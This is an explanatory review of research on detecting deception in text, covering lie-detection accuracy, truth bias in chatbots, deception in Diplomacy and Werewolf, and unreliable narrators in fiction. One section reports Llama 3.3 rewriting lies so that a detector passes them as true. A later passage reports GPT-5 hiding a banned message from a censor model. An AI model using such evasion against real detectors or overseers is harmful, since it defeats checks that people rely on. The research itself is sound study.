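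Writing style may also help reveal lies. Some researchers think lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so they expect liars to write simpler sentences and use fewer words like "but" and "except". Liars may also say "I" less often, to distance themselves from the lie, or contradict themselves because they have no memory of the events to rely on.

None of these cues is strong. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) converts earlier findings into accuracy on an equal mix of truths and lies, where guessing would score 50%. Single cues that software measures by counting words give 55.2%, and the presence of checkable details gives 59.7%.

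Some cues are linked to lying in one case and to honesty in another. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) cites research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less often, while those from collectivist cultures used it more. In the paper's own measurements, a varied vocabulary was associated with lying in three collections of English texts, although theory links it to honesty.

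These cues also do not help detect honest mistakes, since someone who has mixed up two evenings may describe the wrong one in rich, checkable detail.

### How researchers know who lied

To train or test a detector, researchers need accounts they already know to be honest or dishonest. One way to get them is a mock crime, in which some participants carry out a staged theft, others do something harmless, and all deny the theft. The researchers know what everyone did, so they can check each statement. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports and found that only 12.46% had verifiable ground truth of this kind.

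The most common method, used in 38.06% of reports, is to instruct participants to lie or be honest and trust them to comply. But people telling the truth may add invented details without noticing, and liars often borrow from real memories.

In about a quarter of the reports, researchers inferred who was lying from indirect evidence, such as a court's decision or annotators' impressions. If a court convicted a defendant partly because his testimony sounded false, a model can match the label by classifying the same testimony as false, even if he was telling the truth. Markowitz and Levine cite work by Miah and colleagues (2025), in which models such as GPT-4o were nearly 80% accurate on trial transcripts but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Some of the accuracy on trial transcripts may reflect agreement with the court rather than lie detection.

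Ott and colleagues first published the most widely reused collection, a set of hotel reviews, in 2011. They took the genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to write the fake ones. A classifier can therefore score well by telling travellers from paid crowdworkers, even if it can't detect lies. Loconte and colleagues warn that this may have inflated results, and 74 of their 289 reports used these reviews.

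### Is there a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 classifiers tested on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on balanced data (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). Accuracy was 4.7 points lower when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset than the one it was trained on. Compared with simpler statistical methods, smaller language models such as BERT, which researchers usually train further for the task, scored 3.5 points higher, and large language models scored 1.2 points lower.

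This last result is weak evidence about current systems. It comes from 12 reports available when the literature search ended in March 2025, and researchers mostly prompted the models without training them to detect lies.

Loconte and colleagues argue that verbal lie detection has reached a ceiling of 70–75% accuracy. They point out that very different methods are about equally accurate. People who score statements by hand for signs of real memory reach about 70%, and interviews designed to make lying more taxing reach 71%. Better software has added little in 25 years. Loconte and colleagues attribute much of the problem to poor data, rather than concluding that the words contain no further information, and expect the ceiling to hold under "current research conventions".

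But a classifier could do better than the average of existing ones, and the agreement between methods may be partly accidental. Loconte and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have often tested the hand-scoring methods on small samples and on the same statements they used to develop them, which inflates accuracy.

A limit of text itself would depend on how far honest and dishonest writing overlap. With equal numbers of truths and lies, the best possible detector assigns each text to whichever group is more likely to have produced it. Its accuracy is

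(1 + d) / 2

where d measures how much the two groups' writing differs, from 0 if they write the same things equally often to 1 if no text could come from both. An accuracy of 74.4% corresponds to a d of about 0.49. Hotel reviews, alibis and political opinions are unlikely to share the same d, so one ceiling for all of them would be a coincidence.

Velutharambath and colleagues created texts in which d seems to be close to zero. They had people write persuasive arguments about factual claims, such as whether camels store water or fat in their humps, and recorded what each writer believed. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, whether or not the claim was true. None of the usual cues had a statistically significant correlation with lying. A language model trained on each collection in turn scored close to 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) on opinions about issues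 such as abortion, but only about as well as random guessing on the new arguments. Prompted models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, did little better.

This looks like a real limit, but only for this kind of text. Someone arguing about camels isn't describing a memory, so cues that depend on memory don't apply. Accounts of personal experience are closer to testimony. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) describes a collection of 2,088 statements about events in people's lives, some of which mixed lies with the truth. It reports 64% accuracy for a Llama 3 8B model trained to separate the honest statements from the others. A typical deceptive statement was about two-thirds true, and its writer had largely drawn the false parts from other real experiences.

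Bad labels can push measured accuracy in either direction. The hotel reviews probably raise it, because the two groups of writers differ in other ways. Wrong labels lower it, because some correct answers are counted as errors. Loconte and colleagues estimate that assigned but unverifiable lies raise accuracy by 5.7 points compared with verifiable ones, but their adjustments can be fragile. For the least trustworthy labels, the same statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, far below chance, and they warn that it cannot separate the effect of those labels from the effect of their online sources. The figure of 70–75% is therefore better evidence about the datasets researchers have used than about how well lies can be detected from text.

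### When lies are rare

Most tests include about as many lies as truths, but lies are usually much rarer in ordinary life. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are lies, and a detector correctly identifies 74.4% of the lies and 74.4% of the truthful accounts.

| | Flagged as lies | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Honest accounts | 243 | 707 | 950 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

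Only 37 of the 280 flagged accounts are lies, or about 13%. If p is the proportion of lies and a is the detector's accuracy, the general formula is

share of flagged accounts that are lies = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Because only 5% of all accounts are lies, the detector would have to be right 95% of the time for even half of the accounts it flags to be lies. It is somewhat more useful for clearing people, since under 2% of the accounts it clears are lies.

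Overall accuracy can hide this problem. When nine out of ten statements belong to one class, Loconte and colleagues' analysis predicts that a typical classifier will be 83.6% accurate. That is higher than 74.4%, but lower than the 90% a program would score by always choosing the more common class.

### Truth bias

Truth bias is a tendency to judge statements honest whether or not they are. People have it, and early chatbots had it more strongly. Markowitz and Hancock tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard in 2024. According to Markowitz and Levine's summary, the models were about as accurate as people but judged almost every statement honest, even when a prompt was meant to make them suspicious. They remained strongly truth-biased when told what proportion of the statements were lies. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the truth bias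 of early models at 67% to 99%, and cites 2025 work in which reasoning models judged 59.3% of statements honest, compared with 71.0% for other models.

Markowitz and Levine's own experiment shows how easily a prompt can shift this tendency. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 700 statements from five collections, about half of them lies. Each prompt set out the principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, the model also received relevant passages from that theory's literature, and the experiment produced 39,200 judgements in total.

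Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as people usually achieve. Accuracy was almost identical with the extra passages (54.5%) and without them (54.6%). The theory the models were given mostly changed how readily they accused people of lying. Depending on the theory, they judged between 32.2% and 88.1% of statements honest, while their accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%.

The most trusting prompts used truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe one another because most communication is honest. The most suspicious prompts used the theory that liars avoid checkable details. If half the statements were lies, a model with accuracy A that judged a proportion B of the statements honest would have correctly identified A − B + ½ of the lies and A + B − ½ of the truths. Even at the highest accuracy for any theory, a model would have caught only about a fifth of the lies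 with the trusting prompts, and would have judged about 59% of the truths to be lies with the suspicious ones.

Across all the theories, the models judged an average of 58.3% of statements honest. This is lower than the rates for early models, but it doesn't show that truth bias has faded. Every prompt described a theory, so the average depends on which theories the researchers chose, and they didn't test the models without one to measure their default rate. Two of the four models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, also date from 2024.

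Truth bias isn't always a mistake. If 95% of accounts are honest, a judge who labels them all honest will be correct 95% of the time but will never catch a liar.

The reasons models give for trusting a statement are more worrying. In their basic prompt, Velutharambath and colleagues told models that a writer could hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than factual accuracy. They then examined the explanations Mistral 7B gave for its errors. One writer argued, correctly but against their own belief, that camels don't store water in their humps. The model judged the writer honest because "the author is providing correct information". By that reasoning, the would-be accomplice who turned the key out of habit would also be honest. The model also often made the opposite error, calling sincere writers deceptive because they had their facts wrong.

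Asking models to reason step by step didn't solve this. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B labeled more texts deceptive but didn't consistently become more accurate. The larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B mostly kept their truth bias.

### Rewriting a lie so that it passes

A liar can try to evade a detector that relies on style by telling the same lie in a different style. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and Llama 3.3 could do this. The detector was a small language model trained to distinguish accounts of remembered events from accounts of invented ones, and it was 78% accurate. They used only statements that it had classified correctly and with confidence.

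Each attacker had up to ten attempts to rewrite a statement so that the detector would reverse its verdict. Each rewrite had to keep the meaning and roughly the length of the original. After each attempt, the attacker saw the detector's verdict and its confidence. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded.

| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as the truth | 52.7% | 90.6% |
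| Make a truth pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

To make a lie sound true, people added perceptual detail and cut words about thinking, and they did the reverse to make a truth sound false. Llama's changes made statements look more truthful on both measures in both tasks. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working idea of how lies read, even if they can't explain it, and that Llama lacks one.

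The results may partly reflect the detector, which could simply treat polished prose as truthful. When Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama to paraphrase the statements once, without mentioning lies, 35.4% of the lies passed as truthful. When they told it to make the statements sound true, 53.8% passed on the first attempt. The instructions therefore helped, but ordinary rewording was enough for many of the lies to pass. Such rewording almost never made a truth look like a lie. Because the experiment used only one detector, it can't show whether Llama lacked an idea of how lies read or whether its usual polish hid any signs of lying that it added.

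The labels are also a problem, because the "lies" were stories people made up on request for research on memory and imagination. A suspect inventing an alibi has more to lose and may write differently. Still, a detector that treats smooth prose as a sign of truth will be easy to fool now that anyone can ask a chatbot to tidy up a statement.

### What a conversation adds

A conversation can give a lie detector evidence beyond the speaker's style, such as what the speaker stands to gain, how other people respond and what the speaker does next. Researchers often study this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so they have to decide whether to trust promises that nobody can enforce.

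Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected messages from twelve games between people. Senders marked which of their own messages were lies, and receivers marked which ones they suspected. The senders' labels are direct evidence of sincerity, which court verdicts and scraped reviews don't provide. Senders marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%, almost exactly the rate in the example above.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used these messages to test whether incentives help expose lies. Their system extracts the moves a message proposes. It then uses part of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program, to estimate how good each player's position would be if the players kept or broke the agreement.

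Suppose Austria proposes a joint attack to Italy. Italy's position would be worth 8 if both carried out the plan, 5 if Austria did its part but Italy followed its own plan, and 2 if Italy did its part and Austria betrayed it. The system calculates three quantities:

- Bait is what Italy seems to gain by agreeing, which is 8 − 5 = 3.
- Switch is what Italy loses if it agrees and Austria breaks its word, which is 8 − 2 = 6.
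- Edge is what a treacherous Austria gains if Italy falls for the plan. If Austria's position would be worth 9 with Italy's cooperation and 4 without it, the edge is 5.

If the bait, switch and edge are all large, this suggests that the offer is too good to be true. A classifier combines these three numbers with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, it flagged about 20 messages, all but one of which were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, and for 41 of those the system had found no proposed move to evaluate. Considering incentives helped it detect false offers but not lies such as false excuses.

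Wongkamjan and colleagues compared this with prompting Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model the message, the state of the board and the moves Cicero predicted the sender would make. It flagged 45.5% of messages as lies, and only 9.5% of those were lies, compared with 8% if it had flagged messages at random. The model tended to treat any difference between a proposal and Cicero's prediction as a sign of lying, although a player in Diplomacy usually has several reasonable moves. Llama 3.1 8B is old and small, so the result doesn't show how well a current model would use the same information.

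The classifier's one false alarm shows that having an incentive to lie doesn't prove someone is lying. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking its promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre, but it kept the promise.

A player's later moves can also be misleading evidence of a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried the system on a larger collection, which included games with Cicero and had no labels showing which messages were lies. Human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the messages it flagged by comparing what the senders promised with the moves they made. But a player who makes a sincere promise and then changes his mind hasn't lied. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a better comparison, which also uses the moves a player had planned before negotiating. A player is more likely to be lying if his promise already conflicts with his plans when he makes it.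 The paper also notes that players who intend a betrayal may deceive their victims without lying outright, and checking individual promises could miss that.

In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Mafia, a few players have secret hostile roles and the others try to identify them through discussion and voting. The rules determine who has a reason to deceive, but not which statements are lies. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of Mafia games and pick out the two mafia players. GPT-4 Turbo did better than chance, but was less successful when the players were language models than when they were people. The study counted everything the mafia said as a lie, so it measured how well GPT-4 Turbo identified roles, not lies. Players with hostile roles can also tell the truth, as when a werewolf correctly says that another player voted twice for the same person. *Tells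 of a Lying Machine* (2026), which studies Werewolf dialogue written by language models, does not treat a player's role as proof that a particular statement is false.

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, designed a version of Werewolf that labels each statement separately. After speaking, a model privately records whether it was being deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted it, changed the subject or made it up. The other players rate how suspicious the statement seemed, from 0 to 1. Each player's suspicion of a speaker then changes according to the formula

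new suspicion = 0.7 × latest rating + 0.3 × previous suspicion

If a speaker's suspicion score is 0.2 and their next statement is rated 0.9, the score rises to 0.69. Two harmless statements, each rated 0.1, then lower it to about 0.28 and then 0.15. This averaging prevents one awkward remark from ruining a player's reputation, but it also makes suspicion fade almost as quickly after a serious lie as after a clumsy phrase. A person who had caught a suspect in a lie would probably remember it for longer.

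This experiment's scores call for caution because the abstract counts 7,320 statements while the results tables cover only 324, but the pattern of suspicion is still informative. Players with protective roles drew at least as much suspicion as the werewolves. The Seer, who can secretly learn other players' roles, often had a good reason to withhold information and seemed less suspicious after revealing it. The Doctor tries to protect one player each night without knowing whom the werewolves will attack. The other players found the Doctor more suspicious when the protection failed (62.1%) than when it worked (54.3%), so they may have mistaken bad luck for dishonesty.

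## How truth is settled inside a story, and whether models catch contradictions

When a game of Werewolf ends, the players can learn the secret roles and see who had a reason to lie. Readers of a novel can't check a narrator this way. If the narrator says he locked the door at nine, there is no real door to inspect, and normally his saying so makes it true in the story. A reader who suspects him has to find the evidence in his own narration.

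### Filling in what the narrator leaves out

Narrators leave most of their world undescribed. Conan Doyle never mentions Sherlock Holmes's liver, but readers assume he has one. In *Truth in fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule that covers both what a narrator states and what he leaves out. The rule starts with the possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which someone tells the story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if it is true in the ones most like the real world.

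Holmes lives in Baker Street in all these worlds, because the teller is telling the truth about him. He has a liver in the nearest ones, because lacking one would be a needless departure from reality. The size of his liver varies among the nearest worlds, so the story doesn't determine it.

Lewis offered a second version, which starts from what the author's community openly believed instead of from the real world. The two versions give different results for "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by a bell rope. Many readers take the snake for a Russell's viper. According to Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014), that species is not a constrictor and couldn't have climbed the rope. Holmes therefore got the case wrong on the first version, but right on the second, because Conan Doyle's readers shared no belief that would have ruled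 out his explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) favours the second version here, since Conan Doyle's ignorance of snakes shouldn't make his detective a bungler. But that version also has odd results, such as implying that God exists in every Victorian novel that doesn't raise the question, because Victorian society took his existence for granted. A language model can draw on more zoology than Conan Doyle could, so if it reads stories according to the first version, it may find mistakes that neither he nor his readers would have recognised.

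Readers also fill gaps in a story with what they know from other stories. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis imagines a dragon called Scrulch. Scrulch breathes fire even if his tale barely mentions it, because readers know from other stories that dragons do.

This is why an ordinary fact-check fails on fiction. Suppose the narrator of a fantasy novel writes, "On the night of 3 May a dragon burned down the mill. I was at home, and had locked the door at nine." Forty pages later, he mentions that he came back from sea on 5 May. A fact-checking system would reject the dragon and find no record of the voyage. A reader would accept the dragon but notice that the narrator can't have been at home on 3 May if he was still at sea. In a realist novel, the reader would also doubt him because of the dragon.

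### When the narrator's word is not enough

Lewis's rule assumes that someone is telling the story as known fact, which a lying narrator is not doing. Lewis addressed this exception in a footnote. If the storyteller presents himself as a madman, for example, the relevant worlds are those in which a madman really is raving.

In the postscripts, Lewis applies this to a song in which a stockman called Ugly Dave boasts about his riding and shearing until he claims to be "duke of every blasted thing". The singer is pretending to be a man who tells boastful lies, so in the story Dave is a liar and not a duke. But Lewis admits he can't explain how this differs from pretending to be a truthful Dave, who would sing the same words.

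The philosopher Gregory Currie instead argued that readers imagine a fictional author who tells the story as known fact. On his account, a claim is true in the story if an informed reader could reasonably infer that this author believes it. When the narrator is unreliable, the fictional author is a separate, well-informed figure speaking in the narrator's voice. Readers of Dave's song can infer that its fictional author doesn't believe the boasts. In *Unreliability refigured* (1995), Currie treats understanding a narrative as essentially inferring intentions.

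Critics quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy see no good reason to invent a hidden truthful narrator just to account for an untruthful one. Baker, in *People Always Think Something's All True*, argues that neither account fully handles unreliable narrators, though Currie's can arguably handle exaggeration like Dave's. *Truth in Fiction Reprised* (2022) defends Lewis's account, provided it is developed along the lines of his postscripts.

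Both accounts are more useful for interpreting a narrator the reader already knows is unreliable than for detecting one. Dave boasts so much that readers can tell he is unreliable without needing a contradiction. A more careful liar may give no such sign, in which case the best evidence is usually a claim that conflicts with something else in the text.

### From a clash to an explanation

To use a contradiction, a reader has to keep a record of who asserted what, notice that two of the assertions can't both be true, and decide why. In the example, both dates come from the narrator. If the harbour master had supplied the second one, the reader would also have to consider whether to believe the harbour master. (Some schemes for classifying narrators treat contradiction by another character as a category of its own.)

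The clash alone doesn't explain itself. The rest of the story might favour any of four explanations.

| Explanation | What else the story might contain |
|---|---|
| The author slipped | Nothing depends on the dates, and no character notices the problem |
| The narrator is mistaken | He had a fever that week and mixes up other dates too |
| The narrator is lying | He owed the miller money, and the voyage would give him an alibi |
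| The author left it open on purpose | Other details support each date, and the ending depends on which is right without settling it |

Conan Doyle made a famous slip of this kind when he put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in some Holmes stories and in his leg in others. Watson narrates most of the stories, but readers don't usually conclude that he is lying about his military service, because the plots don't depend on where the wound is.

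Lewis first suggested that when a story contradicts itself, only what holds in every consistent version is true in it, so Watson has a wound but not in any particular place. He later preferred to count as true whatever holds in at least one consistent part of the story. It is then true that Watson has a shoulder wound and true that he has a leg wound, but not true that he has both. A reader can use either method to decide what to believe after an author's slip. The second method, applied to a liar, would count his lie as true in the story along with the facts that expose it.

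### Finding plot holes

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models notice contradictions in stories. They build on Lewis to define a continuity error, which they treat as the most general kind of plot hole. If F is the set of claims that are true in the story, a claim p is a continuity error when

F without p ⇒ not p

In other words, everything else in the story implies that p is false. A fuller version lets readers use their background beliefs as well.

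By this definition, both of the sailor's claims are errors. If the claim that he was at home is removed, the rest of the story implies that he wasn't, and if the claim that he was at sea is removed, the rest implies that he had already returned. The definition therefore can't determine which claim is wrong. Applying it also requires knowing beforehand which claims belong in F, and a narrator's lie doesn't belong there because it isn't true in the story.

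For the benchmark, Ahuja and colleagues avoided this difficulty by planting the errors themselves. They had a model divide a story into three acts and pick a fact from the first act that was moderately important to the plot. Another model rewrote the whole story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so a character might be an only child in act one and have a brother in act three. At least three people checked each edited story, and about 70% passed. The final set has 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, mostly old tales and legends averaging 731 words.

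A model had to decide whether a story contained an error and, for the stricter score, identify the sentences that contradicted each other. A second set had 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words.

| | Short: error or not | Short: with location | Long: error or not | Long: with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 76% | 68% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
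| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 38% | 53% | 16% |
| Always answering "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

The gap between the two scores is the share of stories in which a model correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong sentences. For Llama, that was 19% of the short stories and 37% of the long ones. Llama would have done better on the stricter score if it had never reported an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the nine students on the short stories, though the students read only 50 of them. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what the leading systems of late 2026 can do.

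Ahuja and colleagues examined the models' mistakes and found that models sometimes reported a continuity error because a character was bluffing or pretending to be kind. The models correctly identified a mismatch between the character's words and actions, but treated it as the author's mistake. They also misread magic in fairy tales as a breach of logic. The students rarely made either mistake, and most of their errors came from overlooking details.

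This is a serious weakness for detecting lying narrators, because a reader who attributes every inconsistency to careless writing will fail to recognize that the narrator is lying, even after finding the evidence.

Models can also introduce contradictions when they retell a story. In one fairy tale, a dragon falls into a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon seemed to give chase while asleep. If a model summarises a long novel before judging its narrator, it could attribute the summary's mistakes to the narrator.

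### Matching testimony to evidence

In *TurnaboutLLM*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2025) used contradictions that professional writers had deliberately written into the detective games *Ace Attorney* and *Danganronpa*. The player reads what a witness says and presents the piece of evidence that contradicts it. A witness might say that the attacker struck twice when the medical report records a single blow. The solution may require several steps of reasoning about times, places or people's behaviour.

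The benchmark has 306 such puzzles. On average, a model chooses among 5.7 statements and 21.1 pieces of evidence, or about 120 possible pairs, so guessing would rarely succeed. DeepSeek R1 did best of the 12 models tested, with 45.72% correct. All but one model chose the right piece of evidence more often than the right statement, although there were almost four times as many pieces of evidence as statements. Asking models to reason step by step rarely helped, and wrong answers usually came after longer reasoning than right ones.

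In another version, the models also received the full story up to that point, about 44,000 words on average. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 by roughly 15% but made the smaller Llama 3.1 models worse. The larger models could evidently use details from far back in the story, as readers of novels must.

The models may have seen some of the solutions in training, because Yuan and colleagues took some of the puzzles and their solutions from a public fan website. To test for this, they removed all descriptions of the characters and evidence, and four models still solved about 15% of the puzzles. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to guesses based on the names of the evidence alone, and conclude that the models had memorised little. But 15% is far above chance, and remembering some of the solutions could produce the same result.

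The games also make the reader's job easier, because the player knows that a contradiction exists and can usually trust the evidence over the witness. In a novel narrated by the witness, the reader would learn of the medical report only through him. Models taking the benchmark don't have to say who committed the crime, or whether the witness is lying or mistaken, so it tests how well they find a contradiction but not how well they explain it.

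### Contradictions in stories that models write

In *Lost in Stories* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues examined contradictions that language models introduce by accident when writing long stories. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, uses 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automatic checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs and quotes any that conflict. GPT-5 averaged 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.66 for the worst model, LongAlign-13B. Many of the contradictions concerned factual details or the order of events. Conflicting dates were separated by almost 30% of the story's length on average, so a checker that compares only neighbouring paragraphs would miss most of them.

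To test the checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 550 of them, while professional web novelists found 171. About 88% of the checker's reports were correct, which implies about 72 false alarms, or 0.36 per story. The checker reported 0.37 errors per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so false alarms could account for many of them. But some of the 72 may have been real contradictions that nobody planted, and false alarms must have been rarer in GPT-5's stories, where the checker reported only 0.09 errors per story.

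The checker's treatment of time matters more for unreliable narrators. When two statements conflict, it is designed to treat the earlier one as true and the later one as the error. That is reasonable if a model has forgotten what it wrote, but wrong for a novel in which the narrator confesses on the last page that he was never at sea. The checker might well flag the solution of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* as an error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish mistakes from intentional contradictions, such as surprise endings and deliberately delayed information.

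### What readers know about a text before they start

Readers choose between these explanations partly by using what they know from outside the text, such as who wrote it and whether it is a novel or a memoir. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) found in *Beneath the Surface* that models also change their interpretations of allegories when given this kind of information.

They had models write stories that alluded to 27 historical events without naming the people or places involved. Other models then interpreted the stories in the role of a critic, a "deep reader" or a historian. Only the historian was told to look for a historical connection. In some runs the prompt also gave an author's name that suited the event, such as an Indian name for an event in India. The table shows how often three of the models identified the event, first without the author's name and then with it.

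| Role | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 61.5% → 70.0% | 25.6% → 34.1% | 44.8% → 49.1% |
| Deep reader | 44.8% → 57.4% | 25.9% → 31.9% | 45.0% → 51.3% |
| Historian | 93.0% → 95.6% | 63.0% → 72.2% | 65.2% → 69.3% |

The name helped in every case here, but the instruction to look for history helped much more. Each name fitted the event, so the models were right to use it as a clue. The results don't show whether a misleading name would have led them to the wrong event.

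In a harder experiment, models wrote stories meant to hide a banned political message from a censor but reveal it to a sympathetic critic. Gemini 2.5 Pro played both the censor and the critic. GPT-5 was the most successful writer, succeeding in about 2 of up to 10 stories on average. It never succeeded when the censor's file described the writer as disloyal. This suggests that the censor read those stories with more suspicion, although GPT-5 knew what the file said and may have written differently.

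The label "fiction" can matter more than an author's name. In 1980 the *Washington Post* published "Jimmy's World" by Janet Cooke as journalism. It won a Pulitzer Prize, which she returned because she had made up much of the article. The same words would have deceived nobody if they had been published as a short story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites psychological studies in which people checked factual claims less carefully in fiction than in non-fiction, and sometimes formed false beliefs about the real world as a result.

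Models represent something close to this distinction. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found components in three small models that were more active on more story-like passages. Disabling most kinds of these components damaged the models' predictions more on story-like passages than on others. Disabling random components did not have this effect. But a memoir can be as story-like as a novel, so these components may not show whether a model treats a passage as fact or fiction.

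A direct test would give a model the sailor's account twice, once as a chapter of a novel and once as a chapter of a memoir, and ask the same questions each time. The label should change the model's answers about the dragon, but the model should detect the conflicting dates under either label. The label should also change the possible explanations for the conflict. An honest mistake in the memoir would be the narrator's, because the narrator is the author. In the novel, the mistake could be the author's, and the sailor may not be at fault.

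## Classifying unreliable narrators

The sailor gives two dates that can't both be right, but many unreliable narrators never make such a clear mistake. Readers doubt them because they ramble or make excuses, because another character disagrees with them, or because they resemble narrators who have misled readers before. Brei and colleagues used TUNa (Texts with Unreliable Narrators), their labelled collection, to test whether language models can use clues like these.

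### Three kinds of clue

TUNa's categories come from the literary scholar Per Krogh Hansen (2007), who distinguished four forms of unreliable narration by what makes the reader doubt the narrator. Brei and colleagues turned three of them into tasks for language models.

Intranarrational unreliability shows in the narrator's own words, through what critics call verbal tics. Brei and colleagues list seven kinds: admissions of fault or bias, a defensive tone, digressions, hedging ("it seems that"), inconsistencies, gaps in memory, and warnings that the reader may not believe what follows. A text with any one of these counts as having verbal tics.

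In internarrational unreliability, a second point of view gives the reader reason to doubt the narrator. Hansen had in mind narrators whose versions conflict, as in Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, where four witnesses give incompatible accounts of a rape and an apparent murder. In TUNa, a narrator can qualify if any character contradicts them. Brei and colleagues also use the label "same unreliable character over time" for narrators who look back on an unreliable younger self and show no sign of having changed. Their example is a man who says "I used to be a crazy man" and then remembers those days fondly. The reader doubts him because he is so much like his younger self, even though the two don't contradict each other.

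Intertextual unreliability depends on the narrator's resemblance to a familiar type. William Riggan described four of these types in a 1978 study:

- The naïf doesn't understand what is going on around him.
- The madman is frantic, and feels tormented or cut off from other people.
- The pícaro is a rogue who lives by his wits and has a clever justification for everything.
- The clown turns a story around so that a conflict or failure appears in a new light.

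In *Unreliability*, Shen doubts that this form has much to do with other texts. Readers mostly recognise a naive or mad narrator from his language and their knowledge of the world, not by comparing him with narrators in other books. If so, a model would have to use much of the same evidence to spot a mad narrator as to spot verbal tics.

Of the four forms, TUNa leaves out only extratextual unreliability, where readers judge the narrator by their own knowledge or values. This form is the closest to fact-checking, but broader. Hansen's *Unreliable Narration in Cinema* illustrates it with *The Lives of Others*, a 2006 film about a playwright under surveillance in East Germany who later writes a novel about what happened. Hansen suggests viewers could take the whole film to be that novel, in which the playwright makes himself look better than he was. A fact-checker could not settle whether this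 reading is right. Shen uses the term more narrowly, for autobiographies that are consistent but don't match what really happened, which a fact-checker could establish.

Brei and colleagues rule out this fourth form because they assume each text contains the information needed to judge its narrator. This assumption is reasonable for fiction, which often can't be checked against the real world. But 318 of TUNa's 817 texts are by real people describing real events. A hotel reviewer who calmly described a swimming pool that didn't exist would count as reliable.

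### One passage, three labels

The three tasks are easier to compare on a single passage, such as this invented one:

> I think I locked the door at nine, though I'd had a few glasses by then. My sister swears she heard it banging at midnight. People say I left old Mr Pell out in the snow. I prefer to say I gave him some fresh air.

Under TUNa's definitions, it would probably get these labels:

| Task | Label | Evidence |
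|---|---|---|
| Verbal tics | Present | He admits he had been drinking, and says "I think" |
| Second viewpoint | Contradicted by another character | His sister heard the door banging |
| Character type | Clown | He presents leaving a man in the snow as a kindness |

Another annotator might choose pícaro, because the joke about fresh air could be a cunning excuse. Neither label would show whether the narrator is lying, because the labels would be the same whether he was too drunk to remember the door or was sober and invented the drinking as an excuse.

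If he had written only, "I locked the door at nine, and Mr Pell was safe inside," the passage would have no tics, no sister and no joke. An annotator would then have to label him reliable on all three tasks, even if he were lying.

### How Brei and colleagues built and used TUNa

The collection has 499 excerpts from fiction on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, 106 blog posts, 112 Reddit posts and 100 hotel reviews. The Reddit posts come from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Brei and colleagues took only the real reviews from a dataset of real and paid-for ones that lie-detection researchers have often used. The texts are short. The fiction excerpts average 194 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest text has 1,050.

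The ten annotators spent about five minutes on each text. They were told to assume that a narrator was reliable unless the text showed otherwise, and not to guess at missing details. Brei and colleagues estimate that the work took 172 hours, and say the collection is small because of the cost of expert annotation. They avoided using a language model to choose excerpts because it would probably have favoured the easy ones.

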